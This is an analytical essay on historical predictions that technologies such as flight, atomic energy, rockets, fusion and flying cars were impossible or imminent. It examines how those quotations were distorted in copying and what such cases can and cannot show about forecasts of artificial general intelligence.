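# Historical Analogies About "Impossible" Technology and What They Show About AI

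## What the mapmaker of 800 AD is supposed to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People have argued for decades about whether anyone can build it and how soon. Those who expect AGI cite experts who called aircraft and atomic energy impossible shortly before others achieved them, while doubters cite machines that enthusiasts promised and never delivered. Both sides use settled cases from the past to suggest how an open one will end. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on what people in the old cases claimed and what evidence they had at the time.

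In an invented case, someone asks a mapmaker in the year 800 whether a map will ever show every coast on Earth and where its reader is standing. He might answer that this is impossible, which is wrong, since any phone now does it. He might instead answer that it will certainly happen, which is right, but he still could not name an instrument, a voyage or a piece of mathematics that would bring it closer.

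The first version looks like a warning to people who doubt AGI. The second undermines that warning, because the confident mapmaker made a true prediction with no better grounds than his colleague had for the denial. His grounds were arguably worse, since everything anyone knew about travel in 800 counted against him. Hindsight shows whether a prediction came true, not whether the person who made it had good reasons at the time.

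The story also mixes feasibility claims, about whether people can build a technology at all, with timing claims, about when they will. Satellite positioning reached ordinary users in the late twentieth century, so the map the confident mapmaker expected took nearly 1,200 years to arrive. Over that long a wait, someone who is wrong about feasibility can still give the better advice. A patron who believed the doubter and spent nothing on the project would have lost nothing, and neither would his great-grandchildren, while a patron who believed the optimist and took "certainly" to mean "soon" would have ruined himself.

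### What real mapmakers drew

A mapmaker of 800 might not have seen the point of the question. As Michael Livingston explains in *Strange Horizons*, most medieval maps had little to do with finding a route; they hung on cathedral walls or illustrated manuscripts about Creation. The steps towards a modern map came later, from several sources. The compass appeared in Europe in the twelfth century, and sea charts with detailed coastlines in the thirteenth. In the early fifteenth, scholars translated Ptolemy's *Geography*, with its system of latitude and longitude, into Latin. Ptolemy had written it in Greek around 150, so one of the needed ideas was already some 650 years old in 800, but few people in western Europe could read Greek.

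Real mapmakers of about that time were less naive than the one in the story. In the 770s and 780s a Spanish abbot, Beatus of Liébana, wrote a commentary on the Apocalypse, and fourteen large maps in surviving copies derive from a lost original of those years. They show Europe, Asia, Africa and a fourth part of the world beyond the ocean. Some carry a note that the sun's heat keeps this fourth part unknown, which reflects a Greek and Roman theory that a belt around the equator was too hot to cross. So mapmakers in this tradition allowed for land that no one had seen and had a physical, though mistaken, reason why no one had seen it. According to History for Atheists' *Medieval Maps and Monsters*, John of Marignolli, a papal envoy who came home from Asia by way of Java in 1348, noted that he had passed below the equator and concluded that the ancients were wrong.

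The confident mapmaker also has real counterparts. European maps from the fifteenth to the eighteenth century showed a vast southern continent, Terra Australis, for which Princeton University Library's *Terra Australis* says there was little or no evidence. The argument for it, which went back to Aristotle, was that land in the south had to balance the land in the north. After Magellan sailed through his strait in 1520, mapmakers took its southern shore for the edge of the continent. A 1531 world map by Orontius Finaeus labels the land "recently discovered but not yet completely known", which David C. Jolly, in *Was Antarctica Mapped by the Ancients?* (1986), thinks may refer to Magellan's voyage. Gerard Mercator's world map of 1569 was meant to be a "reasoned, justified representation" of the southern hemisphere, according to Avan Judd Stallard's history of the search, as quoted in Myrtle's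 *Review note*.

There is a continent at the South Pole, but the land they argued for was much larger and reached into the temperate zone, and explorers kept sailing through places where it should have been. Whether the prediction counts as correct depends on how loosely one reads it. The method was bad either way, because Mercator also published a map of a north polar continent, with rivers and deltas, and Jolly points out that no such land exists.

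James Cook did better in the 1770s because he had good evidence, though he had not seen the land. The State Library of South Australia's *Antarctica delimited* recounts that after crossing the Antarctic Circle three times, he was convinced that any southern continent lay well inside it and was the source of much of the ice he had met. Some people declined to guess. Of all the mapmakers here, William Grent seems to have judged his evidence best. His early seventeenth-century map, which Jolly quotes, has a note that the southern land "cannot certainly be affirmed either continent or Islands".

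Mapping is a poor model for invention in one respect, because a coast exists before anyone finds it and an unbuilt machine does not. Antarctica was there when Mercator drew his map, so the drawing was already right or wrong. The laws of nature may permit a machine, but somebody still has to design it, pay for it and want it enough to carry on, and people may decide not to. dw2blog compares AI to the voyage of Columbus, suggesting that unknown "continents" of AI capability may lie much nearer than the critics suppose. The blog's advice to keep an open mind is sensible, but the comparison assumes that these capabilities already exist to be found.

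### Four meanings of "impossible"

The doubting mapmaker used one word, and a speaker can mean at least four different things by it.

1. Barred by natural law: no arrangement of matter would do it, whatever the time and money. Perpetual motion is the usual example.
2. No known method: nobody can say how to do it.
3. Not practical: someone could do it, but only at a cost or risk that no sensible person would accept.
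4. Not by a given date: it may come, but not within the period under discussion.

The first meaning implies the other three but is not implied by any of them. The mapmaker, who looks foolish in the story, was wrong only if he meant that nature forbids such a map. He was right if he meant that nobody knew how to make one, that making one was impractical, or that none would exist by any date he was at all likely to have in mind.

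People switch between these meanings, sometimes within one statement. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American war research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate intercontinental rocket was "impossible for many years", which is the fourth meaning. He then added that he did not think anyone in the world knew how to build one, which is the second. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes the testimony as a blunder in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Perhaps it was, but Bush was not making a claim about the laws of physics. Cook was more careful when ice stopped him at 71 degrees south, writing that he would not call it impossible to go farther, only "dangerous and rash". The State Library of South Australia reproduces the passage.

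Even a claim of the first kind can rest on good physics and still be wrong. A commenter in the online discussion *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* gives the example of crystals one atom thick. Theorists had solid grounds for thinking such crystals were unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. As the commenter understands it, the theory was correct for practically infinite sheets but did not apply to finite ones.

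Some writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, take this much further. In their view, described in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), everything looks physically impossible to a mind too weak to see how to do it. A chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders or helicopters. This analogy has the same weakness as the mapmaker one, because it can be used to defend any claim, including perpetual motion. It gives a reason to be less sure of what is impossible, but doesn't help identify which seemingly impossible things will happen.

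### Clarke's two failures and his first law

Clarke sorted mistaken denials into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what they imply. Clarke's main example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb on flight. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster handles the available facts correctly but does not allow that a decisive fact might still be undiscovered. Clarke's companion chapter, "The Failure of Imagination", illustrates this second class with Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy and the philosopher Auguste Comte on the stars. Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could find the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never know their chemistry. The spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off, later provided the method that Comte had assumed would never exist.

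Clarke also has a thought experiment similar to the mapmaker. Someone tells a scientist in 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist calls this nonsense because energy has to come from some definite source, such as a chemical reaction or a coiled spring, and this is over a million times more than a chemical reaction could release. His reasoning is good, but he lacks a fact about uranium that nobody knew until the end of the 1930s.

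The doubting mapmaker belongs mostly with this scientist, though the Greek copies of Ptolemy make the case slightly less clear. The two classes are easy to tell apart only afterwards, because a forecaster can check whether he is ignoring known facts but not whether he is missing an unknown one. Clarke accepts this, and holds that breakthroughs by their nature "can never be anticipated". This should trouble optimists too, since nobody can predict when the decisive discovery will come if nobody can foresee it.

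Clarke drew his law, now known as his first law, from these cases. According to the law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" when he says that something is possible and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. Clarke jokingly defines "elderly" in physics as over thirty. He based the law on examples he had picked because they were errors, though he presents it as a fact of observation.

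Better sampling would not fix a further problem. An undated claim that something is possible can never be proved wrong, because the thing may still come, while a claim that something is impossible can be proved wrong at any time. Over a long enough period, scientists will therefore turn out to be right about some things they called possible and wrong about some they called impossible, however good or bad their judgement.

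Clarke uses Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, as an example of someone whose predictions came true without reasons behind them. Bacon wrote of ships that one man could steer, carriages that needed no animals, and flying machines. Clarke writes that everything in the passage has come true, though it was "more an act of faith than of logic". But in the translation that *Lapham's Quarterly* prints as Bacon's *In the Cloud*, Bacon says that people had already made these devices and that he was acquainted with all of them except the flying machine. He had not seen that one and knew nobody who had, but he did know "a wise man who has thought out the artifice". Its wings, unlike an airliner's, were to beat like a bird's while the pilot turned a crank. The version Clarke quotes also makes Bacon look more prophetic than he was, because it omits two items listed between the flying machine and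 the device for walking on the sea floor. One is a hoist about four fingers broad that could lift a man and his companions out of prison, and the other is an instrument with which one man could drag a thousand toward him against their will.

### Four outcomes

Put the denials and the promises side by side, and let each either come about or not, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | It arrived | It has not arrived |
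|---|---|---|
| Someone declared it impossible | Knowledge of what stars consist of, against Comte | Perpetual motion |
| Someone promised it | Bacon's carriages without animals | Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, as things stood at his death in 1871 |

In arguments from history, optimists about AGI tend to cite the top left corner and pessimists the bottom right. Hardly anyone tells stories about the top right, where an expert correctly predicted that something would not work. This is a selection effect, meaning that people remember and collect some kinds of case more readily than others.

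The right-hand column is also provisional. Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer but never managed to build it. Clarke relates that a dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer wrote that it would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever, but by the 1940s engineers were building electronic machines on his principles. Cases can move from the right column to the left but not back, so a count of failed promises needs a date.

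People also disagree about what would count as the arrival of AGI. Roman Yampolskiy, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, objects to equating AGI with human-level AI because, on his account, humans are not general intelligences. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models perform with human competence at a wide range of tasks outside their explicit training, as Jina AI's *Artificial General Intelligence is cursed and science fiction isn't helping* summarises their argument. Requiring a system to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do is a stricter standard, since a system could meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's test and still be unable to do whole kinds of ordinary work.

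## What experts said about flight, fission, rockets and fusion

Most people know the famous claims that a technology was impossible from lists of quotations, which tend to omit the speaker's reasons and conditions. The earliest printed wording seldom shows that the forecaster was right after all, but it often shows that he was wrong about something other than what the lists suggest. Failed predictions that a technology would arrive need the same checking, because a machine can fail to appear for reasons unrelated to whether anyone could build it.

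### Flight

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in September 1901, before anyone had flown a flying machine. He refused to answer yes or no. If he said no, he expected readers to bring up the philosophers who had called things impossible that later came to pass. The argument from past errors was already familiar, and he rejected it. He thought "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was a bad inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found. Nobody in 1800 would have foreseen the railway or the telephone, but anyone would have foreseen a flying machine, which suggested to him that the old, obvious goals were the ones that stayed out of reach.

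Newcomb also described a case in which the skeptics were right. Congress had paid for a party to travel to Texas and try to make rain with dynamite, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd. Newcomb compared the attempt to expecting an engine to run without fuel.

Newcomb's technical case against flight rested on scaling. If a builder enlarges a machine by a factor *k* in every dimension, its weight grows as *k*³ but its wing area grows only as *k*², so each square foot of wing must carry *k* times as much. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He said he would change his mind given a metal so light and stiff that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and not bend. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, which is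 close to his limit, but it would bend. The Wright brothers didn't need such a metal, because their 1903 machine had about 47 square metres of cloth wing, against Newcomb's 400 of metal, and got its stiffness from struts and wires between two wings.

The scaling law is sound for exact copies flying at the same speed. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a copy twice as large has to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed adds lift. In the chapter reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrote that a plane ten feet square could bear a man at a few hundred feet a second. He also granted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a builder could escape the law by changing the design. He still objected that a machine held up by speed alone would fall "a dead mass" once it slowed to land. Yet Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand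 glides in the 1890s and landed nearly all of them safely, which is why the case fits Clarke's "failure of nerve".

Newcomb's best-known article, "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had built a flying machine with War Department money, and it had fallen into the Potomac two weeks earlier. Newcomb was hopeful that people would eventually fly. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* gives the 1903 wording, in which the twentieth century is "quite likely" to see natural forces that carry people between continents faster than a bird. But he was pessimistic about flying with steel, cloth and wire "in the present state of our knowledge". A Utah newspaper's digest of the article, *The Prospects for Flying*, includes a similar condition, "with our present knowledge of natural capabilities".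 He denied that any known method would work, but he didn't claim that the laws of nature ruled out flight, and he even speculated about switching off gravity.

Newcomb's most quoted sentence is harsher. In it he says it has been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can carry men long distances through the air. Today in Science History traces the sentence only to his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy*. It may be older, because according to the preface the chapter comes mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's*. Newcomb was still publishing it after October 1905, when the Wrights flew 24 miles without landing. In the same chapter he weakened his "quite likely" of 1903 to "it is not impossible".

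Few people believed the reports of those flights, partly because of Newcomb. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Americans saw no need to take two bicycle repairmen seriously when they believed a man of his standing had proved such flight impossible.

His conditions make his claim more reasonable than the lists suggest, but it was still wrong. He had limited it to what was already known, and the Wrights used wood, muslin, wire and a twelve-horsepower petrol engine, all of them known in 1903.

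Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, gave no physical argument for his doubts about heavier-than-air flight, so there is less to check. In 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer and kite experimenter, was trying to save the Aeronautical Society by inviting prominent people to join. According to Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*, six of the eleven council members had resigned and the society had five guineas left. Kelvin answered on 8 December that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected nothing good from the trials he had heard of. He did not use the word "impossible".

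Kelvin is usually quoted as saying "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" in 1895. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks this as a misquotation with no known source, but MacTutor's *Quotations*, on the University of St Andrews' mathematics history site, still prints it beside the real letter.

Debunkers can overdo this, because the false quotation overstates Kelvin's view without reversing it. In a newspaper interview of April 1902 he said that "no balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful". He had just told the interviewer that nobody could navigate the air commercially, so he probably meant that flight would never be practical, but he set no time limit on that prediction. By then he had also given up his earlier exception for balloons.

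*The New York Times* made two statements in 1903. The first was an editorial about Langley's accident, published on 9 October and headed *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The editors supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. They multiplied both figures by a thousand to estimate that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years to build a machine that could fly, provided someone meanwhile did away with the existing relation between weight and strength in materials. The estimate was a joke that contained Newcomb's objection, but people now cite it as a forecast.

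The second came on 10 December, after Langley's machine had failed again. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes the editors' hope that he would stop risking his reputation and wasting time and money on airships. The Wrights flew a week later, so the editors were wrong about flight. Their advice to Langley about his own project was still rather good, since he had failed twice and died in 1906 without having flown.

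In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, has "a thousand years" instead, so the number is uncertain, though both versions show Wilbur's pessimism. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than the published tables led them to expect. This was partly because engineers took a standard constant in the lift formula as 0.005 when the true value is about 0.0033, which alone inflated the predicted lift by half.

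In September 1901, perhaps a month after the gloomy remark, Wilbur told engineers in Chicago that builders already knew how to make wings that would lift and engines light enough to drive them. The remaining problem, he said in the passage reproduced in *The Wright Brothers*, was to balance and steer. Once somebody solved that, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He judged what remained to be done far more accurately than how long it would take.

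### Atomic energy

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called bombarding atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine.

The first half of Rutherford's statement is a good argument, and it was right about the method he was describing. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei with protons. At 250,000 volts, each split released about 17 million electronvolts, roughly seventy times the proton's energy, but only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. The experimenters therefore got back less than a ten-millionth of the energy they put in.

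Ernest Rutherford did not know of a reaction that could keep itself going. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, later recalled that the newspaper report of Rutherford's remarks annoyed him and that he thought of such a reaction as he crossed a street. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If each nucleus that splits releases enough neutrons to split *k* more, one split becomes *k*ⁿ after *n* steps. With *k* equal to 2, eighty steps give about 10²⁴ splits, the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

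Szilard applied for patents in 1934 without knowing which element could sustain a chain reaction, and then spent years failing to find one. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty, which held one of the patents, to have it withdrawn. Days earlier, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found barium in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. This was the first clear evidence of fission, the process that made his idea workable. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

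Historians disagree about how much Rutherford meant by "moonshine". John Jenkin's "Atomic Energy is 'Moonshine': What did Rutherford Really Mean?" (2011) contrasts the public remark with Rutherford's private advice to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that the government should keep an eye on atomic energy. As early as 1916, Rutherford had said in a lecture that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people were living at peace with their neighbours. He is unlikely to have said either if he thought releasing it was physically impossible. He probably saw no practical way to do it with anything then known and wanted to stop newspaper talk, though his private warning doesn't show that he expected success.

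Enrico Fermi's remark comes from Szilard's recollections, published after Szilard's death. Early in 1939, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the danger of a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when the outcome might kill you. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, restates Fermi's view as ninety per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. That is harsher than Szilard's account, in which Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely but did not call it impossible.

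Much of the doubt was about how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus gives off, which nobody had yet measured. By March 1939 Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia University had both found that the number was about two. Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942. Szilard thought that he and Fermi had really disagreed about what caution required. Fermi took it to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and preparing for it.

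### Rockets

On 13 January 1920 *The New York Times* mocked Robert Goddard, an American physicist, for seeming to lack knowledge taught daily in high schools. Goddard had published a paper on reaching high altitudes by rocket, with a passage about sending a charge of flash powder to the Moon. The editors accepted that his rocket might reach the highest part of the atmosphere, but thought it would not work beyond that because it would have nothing to push against. Enough was already known in 1920 to show that they were wrong.

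A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, as Newton's laws imply, and air only slows it down. Goddard had already fired small charges in a vacuum and measured the thrust. Ignoring gravity and drag, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Goddard had measured exhaust speeds of nearly 8,000 feet a second. Escaping the Earth takes about 36,700 feet a second, so the rocket's starting mass would have to be roughly a hundred times its final mass. That was a hard engineering problem in 1920, and an editorial could reasonably have raised it.

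The newspaper printed its correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 set off for the Moon. In it, the paper said that Newton's findings had been confirmed and that it regretted the error.

Richard Woolley made a different kind of claim, about cost and public priorities. Reporters asked him about space travel when he arrived in Britain in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, and he called it "utter bilge". Most lists quote only that phrase. In the fuller version that *Time* printed that month, he added that he didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money, and that the same sum spent on telescopes would teach astronomers more about the universe. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States went on to spend about 25 billion dollars on Apollo, largely to beat the Soviet Union. Woolley's view of what a Moon landing was worth to astronomy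 is still defensible, but he misjudged how much governments would spend, a question on which an astronomer has no special authority.

### Fusion power

The optimists about fusion had better grounds than most. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei to release energy, powers the Sun, and the hydrogen bomb of 1952 had produced it on Earth. In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades".

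In January 1958 British researchers seemed to have nearly achieved controlled fusion. Their machine, ZETA, held a ring of hot hydrogen gas in a magnetic field and gave off neutrons, which fusion produces. Cockcroft, who by then directed the laboratory, told the press he was ninety per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the heated gas. Within months his staff had found that instabilities were accelerating a small number of nuclei, which produced the neutrons, while most of the gas was too cool for fusion.

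John Lawson, a British engineer, had worked out in 1955 how dense and hot the gas must be, and how long it must keep its heat, to give back more energy than it loses. In modern units, for the easiest fuel, the product of density, temperature and confinement time must exceed about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature above 100 million degrees. But physicists could not yet predict how fast heat and particles would escape. Simple theory predicted that leakage would fall with the square of the magnetic field, so that doubling the field would cut it to a quarter. In many early machines, doubling the field only halved it.

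Physics therefore caused the first delay, but later delays owe more to engineering and money. In 1976 American planners drew up several schedules for a demonstration plant, each with its own budget. Under the smallest budget, the plant would never be built, and actual spending later fell below even that level. Fusion researchers often cite this plan in their defence. That defence is fair for people who made forecasts in the 1970s, but not for Bhabha or Cockcroft, whose expectations failed before money was the main constraint.

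Fusion research has made real progress. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules out, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Bhabha's claim that fusion was feasible looks better now than it did in 1975, but his claim about timing failed completely, and there is still no power station that runs on fusion.

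### Nuclear appliances

In June 1955 *The New York Times* quoted Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, saying that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably be a reality within ten years. He had a commercial interest in the idea, and few people are likely to have based plans on his prediction. David Sarnoff, the head of the electronics company RCA, was more influential, and he wrote in *Fortune* the same year that atomic batteries would be "commonplace long before 1980".

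Both devices are physically possible. The Perseverance rover on Mars runs on a nuclear battery that holds 4.8 kilograms of plutonium dioxide, weighs about 45 kilograms and supplies about 110 watts. A 500-watt vacuum cleaner would need five of these batteries, which would weigh about 225 kilograms in total, including 24 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. A small reactor would be even heavier, because shielding people from its radiation takes tonnes of material.

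Cost and shielding ruled out larger nuclear-powered appliances, but nuclear batteries did reach the public in one product, the heart pacemaker. From 1970, surgeons implanted pacemakers that ran on a fraction of a gram of plutonium. They worked well and lasted for decades. Lithium batteries replaced the plutonium ones once they were good enough, and hospitals no longer had to recover plutonium from patients afterwards.

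Demand for a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner was weak from the start, because households could already plug one into a wall socket. Vacuum cleaners in France have run mostly on nuclear power for decades, since reactors supply most of the grid's electricity. Lewyt could claim that this proved him right, though nobody in 1955 would have understood him that way.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build objects by putting reactive molecules in chosen positions. Some would build copies of themselves. In October 1995, *Wired* asked five researchers when a molecular assembler would exist. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025 and averaged 2011. Richard Smalley, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the following year, gave the earliest date.

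By 2001 Smalley was the best-known critic of the idea. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who favour it, quote him in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*: "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." This is less of a reversal than it looks, since an assembler need not copy itself. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom around it. He said the manipulating "fingers" would be too thick to fit into the space, because they would be made of atoms too, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them.

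Drexler answered that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins without the kind of fingers Smalley described. Smalley replied that such machines need water and can make only the materials of living things. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, critics in the later dispute grant that biological molecular machines work but deny that these machines show anything about assemblers for a wide range of other materials. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they don't settle how far human designs can depart from biology.

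In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve. The promised dates passed without an assembler because no one had a method for building the first one, and few people had funding to look for one. No one has tested Smalley's denial either, so the missed dates don't show that physics rules out assemblers.

### Flying cars

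The flying car is unusual among the failed promises because people built it several times. In 1936 a pilot landed an autogiro, an aircraft with an unpowered rotor, in a park in Washington, folded back the blades and drove to the Department of Commerce, which had ordered the aircraft. After the Second World War, the manufacturer Convair hoped to sell 160,000 cars with a detachable wing. A prototype ran out of fuel and crashed in 1947. The usual account is that the pilot had read the car's fuel gauge instead of the aircraft's.

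Moulton Taylor's Aerocar got much further. American regulators certified it in 1956, and a large manufacturer agreed to produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers. He found about half that many, and only six were built.

A flying car's wings get in the way on a road, and its bumpers and gearbox are useless weight in the air, so the buyer gets a poor car and a poor aeroplane for more than the two would cost separately. The buyer also needs a pilot's licence and somewhere to take off. A machine that rises vertically doesn't need a runway, but it needs far more power. The ideal power for hovering is *T*^1.5/√(2ρ*A*), where *T* is the weight in newtons, ρ the density of air and *A* the area the rotors sweep. For a one-tonne vehicle with ten square metres of rotor, this is nearly 200 kilowatts before any losses, perhaps ten times what a car needs at motorway speed. The noise and downdraught would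 also disturb people nearby.

In his 1901 article, Newcomb imagined a Bostonian who takes a pair of wings from the corner of his vestibule and flies to New York, and doubted that the man would get there faster or more cheaply than by rail. He was wrong about the aeroplane but fairly close about personal flight, which cost and inconvenience kept from becoming common.

### How quotations change in copying

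When people copy failed predictions about flight and rockets, nearly all their errors make the forecaster sound more certain and more foolish. Lists of failed predictions are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the errors were random.

The rocket quotation is the clearest example. A list on a Bilkent University page attributes "A rocket will never be able to leave the Earth's atmosphere" to *The New York Times* in 1936, but gives no headline or page number. Other lists date the same sentence to 1920. The 1920 editorial expresses the idea at greater length and more sarcastically, after conceding that Goddard's rocket was a practicable way to reach the top of the atmosphere. Someone seems to have shortened this to one sentence, and people who copied it later kept the quotation marks.

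The same list says that Lee De Forest, a radio pioneer, declared in 1926 that a crewed voyage to the Moon "will never occur regardless of all future advances". In fact, an Associated Press report carried those words on 25 February 1957, which makes the error worse because the first satellite was launched less than eight months later. De Forest is also one of the few people quoted in this way who did rule out every future discovery.

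Newcomb has been misquoted more than anyone. The list at Bilkent University credits him with calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible" and adds that the Wrights flew 18 months later. Today in Science History has found no source for the line. Even a sentence he did write was soon misquoted. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about a record flight in 1911, quotes him as saying "I consider the demonstration" complete, where he had written that it "seems to the writer" complete.

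People misattribute sayings to Kelvin because he was famous and sometimes wrong. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) says he called X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before their discovery. He did doubt the first newspaper reports at the end of 1895, but by 17 January 1896 he had read Wilhelm Röntgen's paper and written to congratulate him. The same page also attributes to Kelvin the remark that physics had nothing new left to discover. There is no evidence that he said it, and it resembles something the American physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894.

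Copying can also make a prediction look better than it was. The University of Houston's *Baden Baden-Powell* shortens Kelvin's letter to "not a molecule of faith" in flight, leaving out his exception for balloons. It then presents Baden-Powell's warning of a hostile "aerostat" over St Paul's as foresight of the bombing of London in the Second World War. An aerostat is a balloon or airship, so the warning fits the Zeppelin raids on London in 1915 much better, and Kelvin's letter had not ruled out balloons.

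Some quotations may be invented. AeroSavvy's *Aviation Quotes* found no reliable source for "It is complete nonsense to believe flying machines will ever work", and no trace of "Sir Stanley Mosley", who supposedly said it in 1905.

### What survives checking

| Person or technology | What the sources support | Kind of claim | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901–1906 | Known materials and engines could not carry people far by air; new discoveries might | No known method | Better design with existing materials |
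| Kelvin, 1896 and 1902 | No faith in flight except by balloon; later, no practical success for balloons either | Not practical | Engineering; he gave little argument |
| *New York Times*, 1903 | One to ten million years, as a joke | Timing | The Wrights flew 69 days later |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Fifty years, by his own account in 1908 | Timing | Better lift data and a method of control |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Bombarding atoms was a hopeless source of power; his private view is disputed | Not practical by known means | The discovery of fission |
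| Fermi, 1939 | A ten per cent chance, as Szilard remembered it | Probability | A measurement made within weeks, then a reactor in 1942 |
| *New York Times*, 1920 | A rocket cannot push itself along in a vacuum | Barred by natural law | The editors had the physics wrong |
| Woolley, 1956 | Nobody would ever pay for space travel | Cost | Cold War rivalry |
| De Forest, 1957 | No crewed Moon voyage, whatever the future advances | Never, for any reason | Apollo, within thirteen years |
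| Fusion power | A method within two decades, promised in 1955 | Timing | Delayed by plasma physics, then by engineering and money |
| Nuclear appliances | Vacuum cleaners by about 1965, batteries everywhere by 1980 | Timing | Shielding, cost and better substitutes |
| Molecular assemblers | An average forecast of 2011, made in 1995 | Timing | No known method; the physics is still in dispute |
| Flying cars | Working vehicles, but no mass market | Demand | Cost, inconvenience and too few buyers |
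| "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" | No known source in Kelvin's writings | None | Misquotation |
| "Unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible" | No known source in Newcomb's writings | None | Unverified |
| "A rocket will never be able to leave the Earth's atmosphere" | Apparently a paraphrase of the 1920 editorial | None | Dated 1920 or 1936, depending on the list |

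## What a list of past errors can and cannot prove

Even if every quotation on the lists were accurate, someone would still have to explain how Simon Newcomb's views on flight are relevant to AGI. People who cite him usually leave out this explanation. Writing out the reasoning in steps exposes gaps that better quotations would not fill.

### The argument from wrong denials

1. Experts called a technology impossible.
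2. The technology arrived.
3. Experts now call AGI impossible, or at least remote.
4. So the experts' view of AGI counts for little. Bolder speakers conclude that AGI will arrive.

A past prediction shows that experts were wrong only if the technology that arrived is the one they called impossible, and often it isn't. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Szilard worked out how to get one. But Rutherford was dismissing the method of his day, which no power station has ever used.

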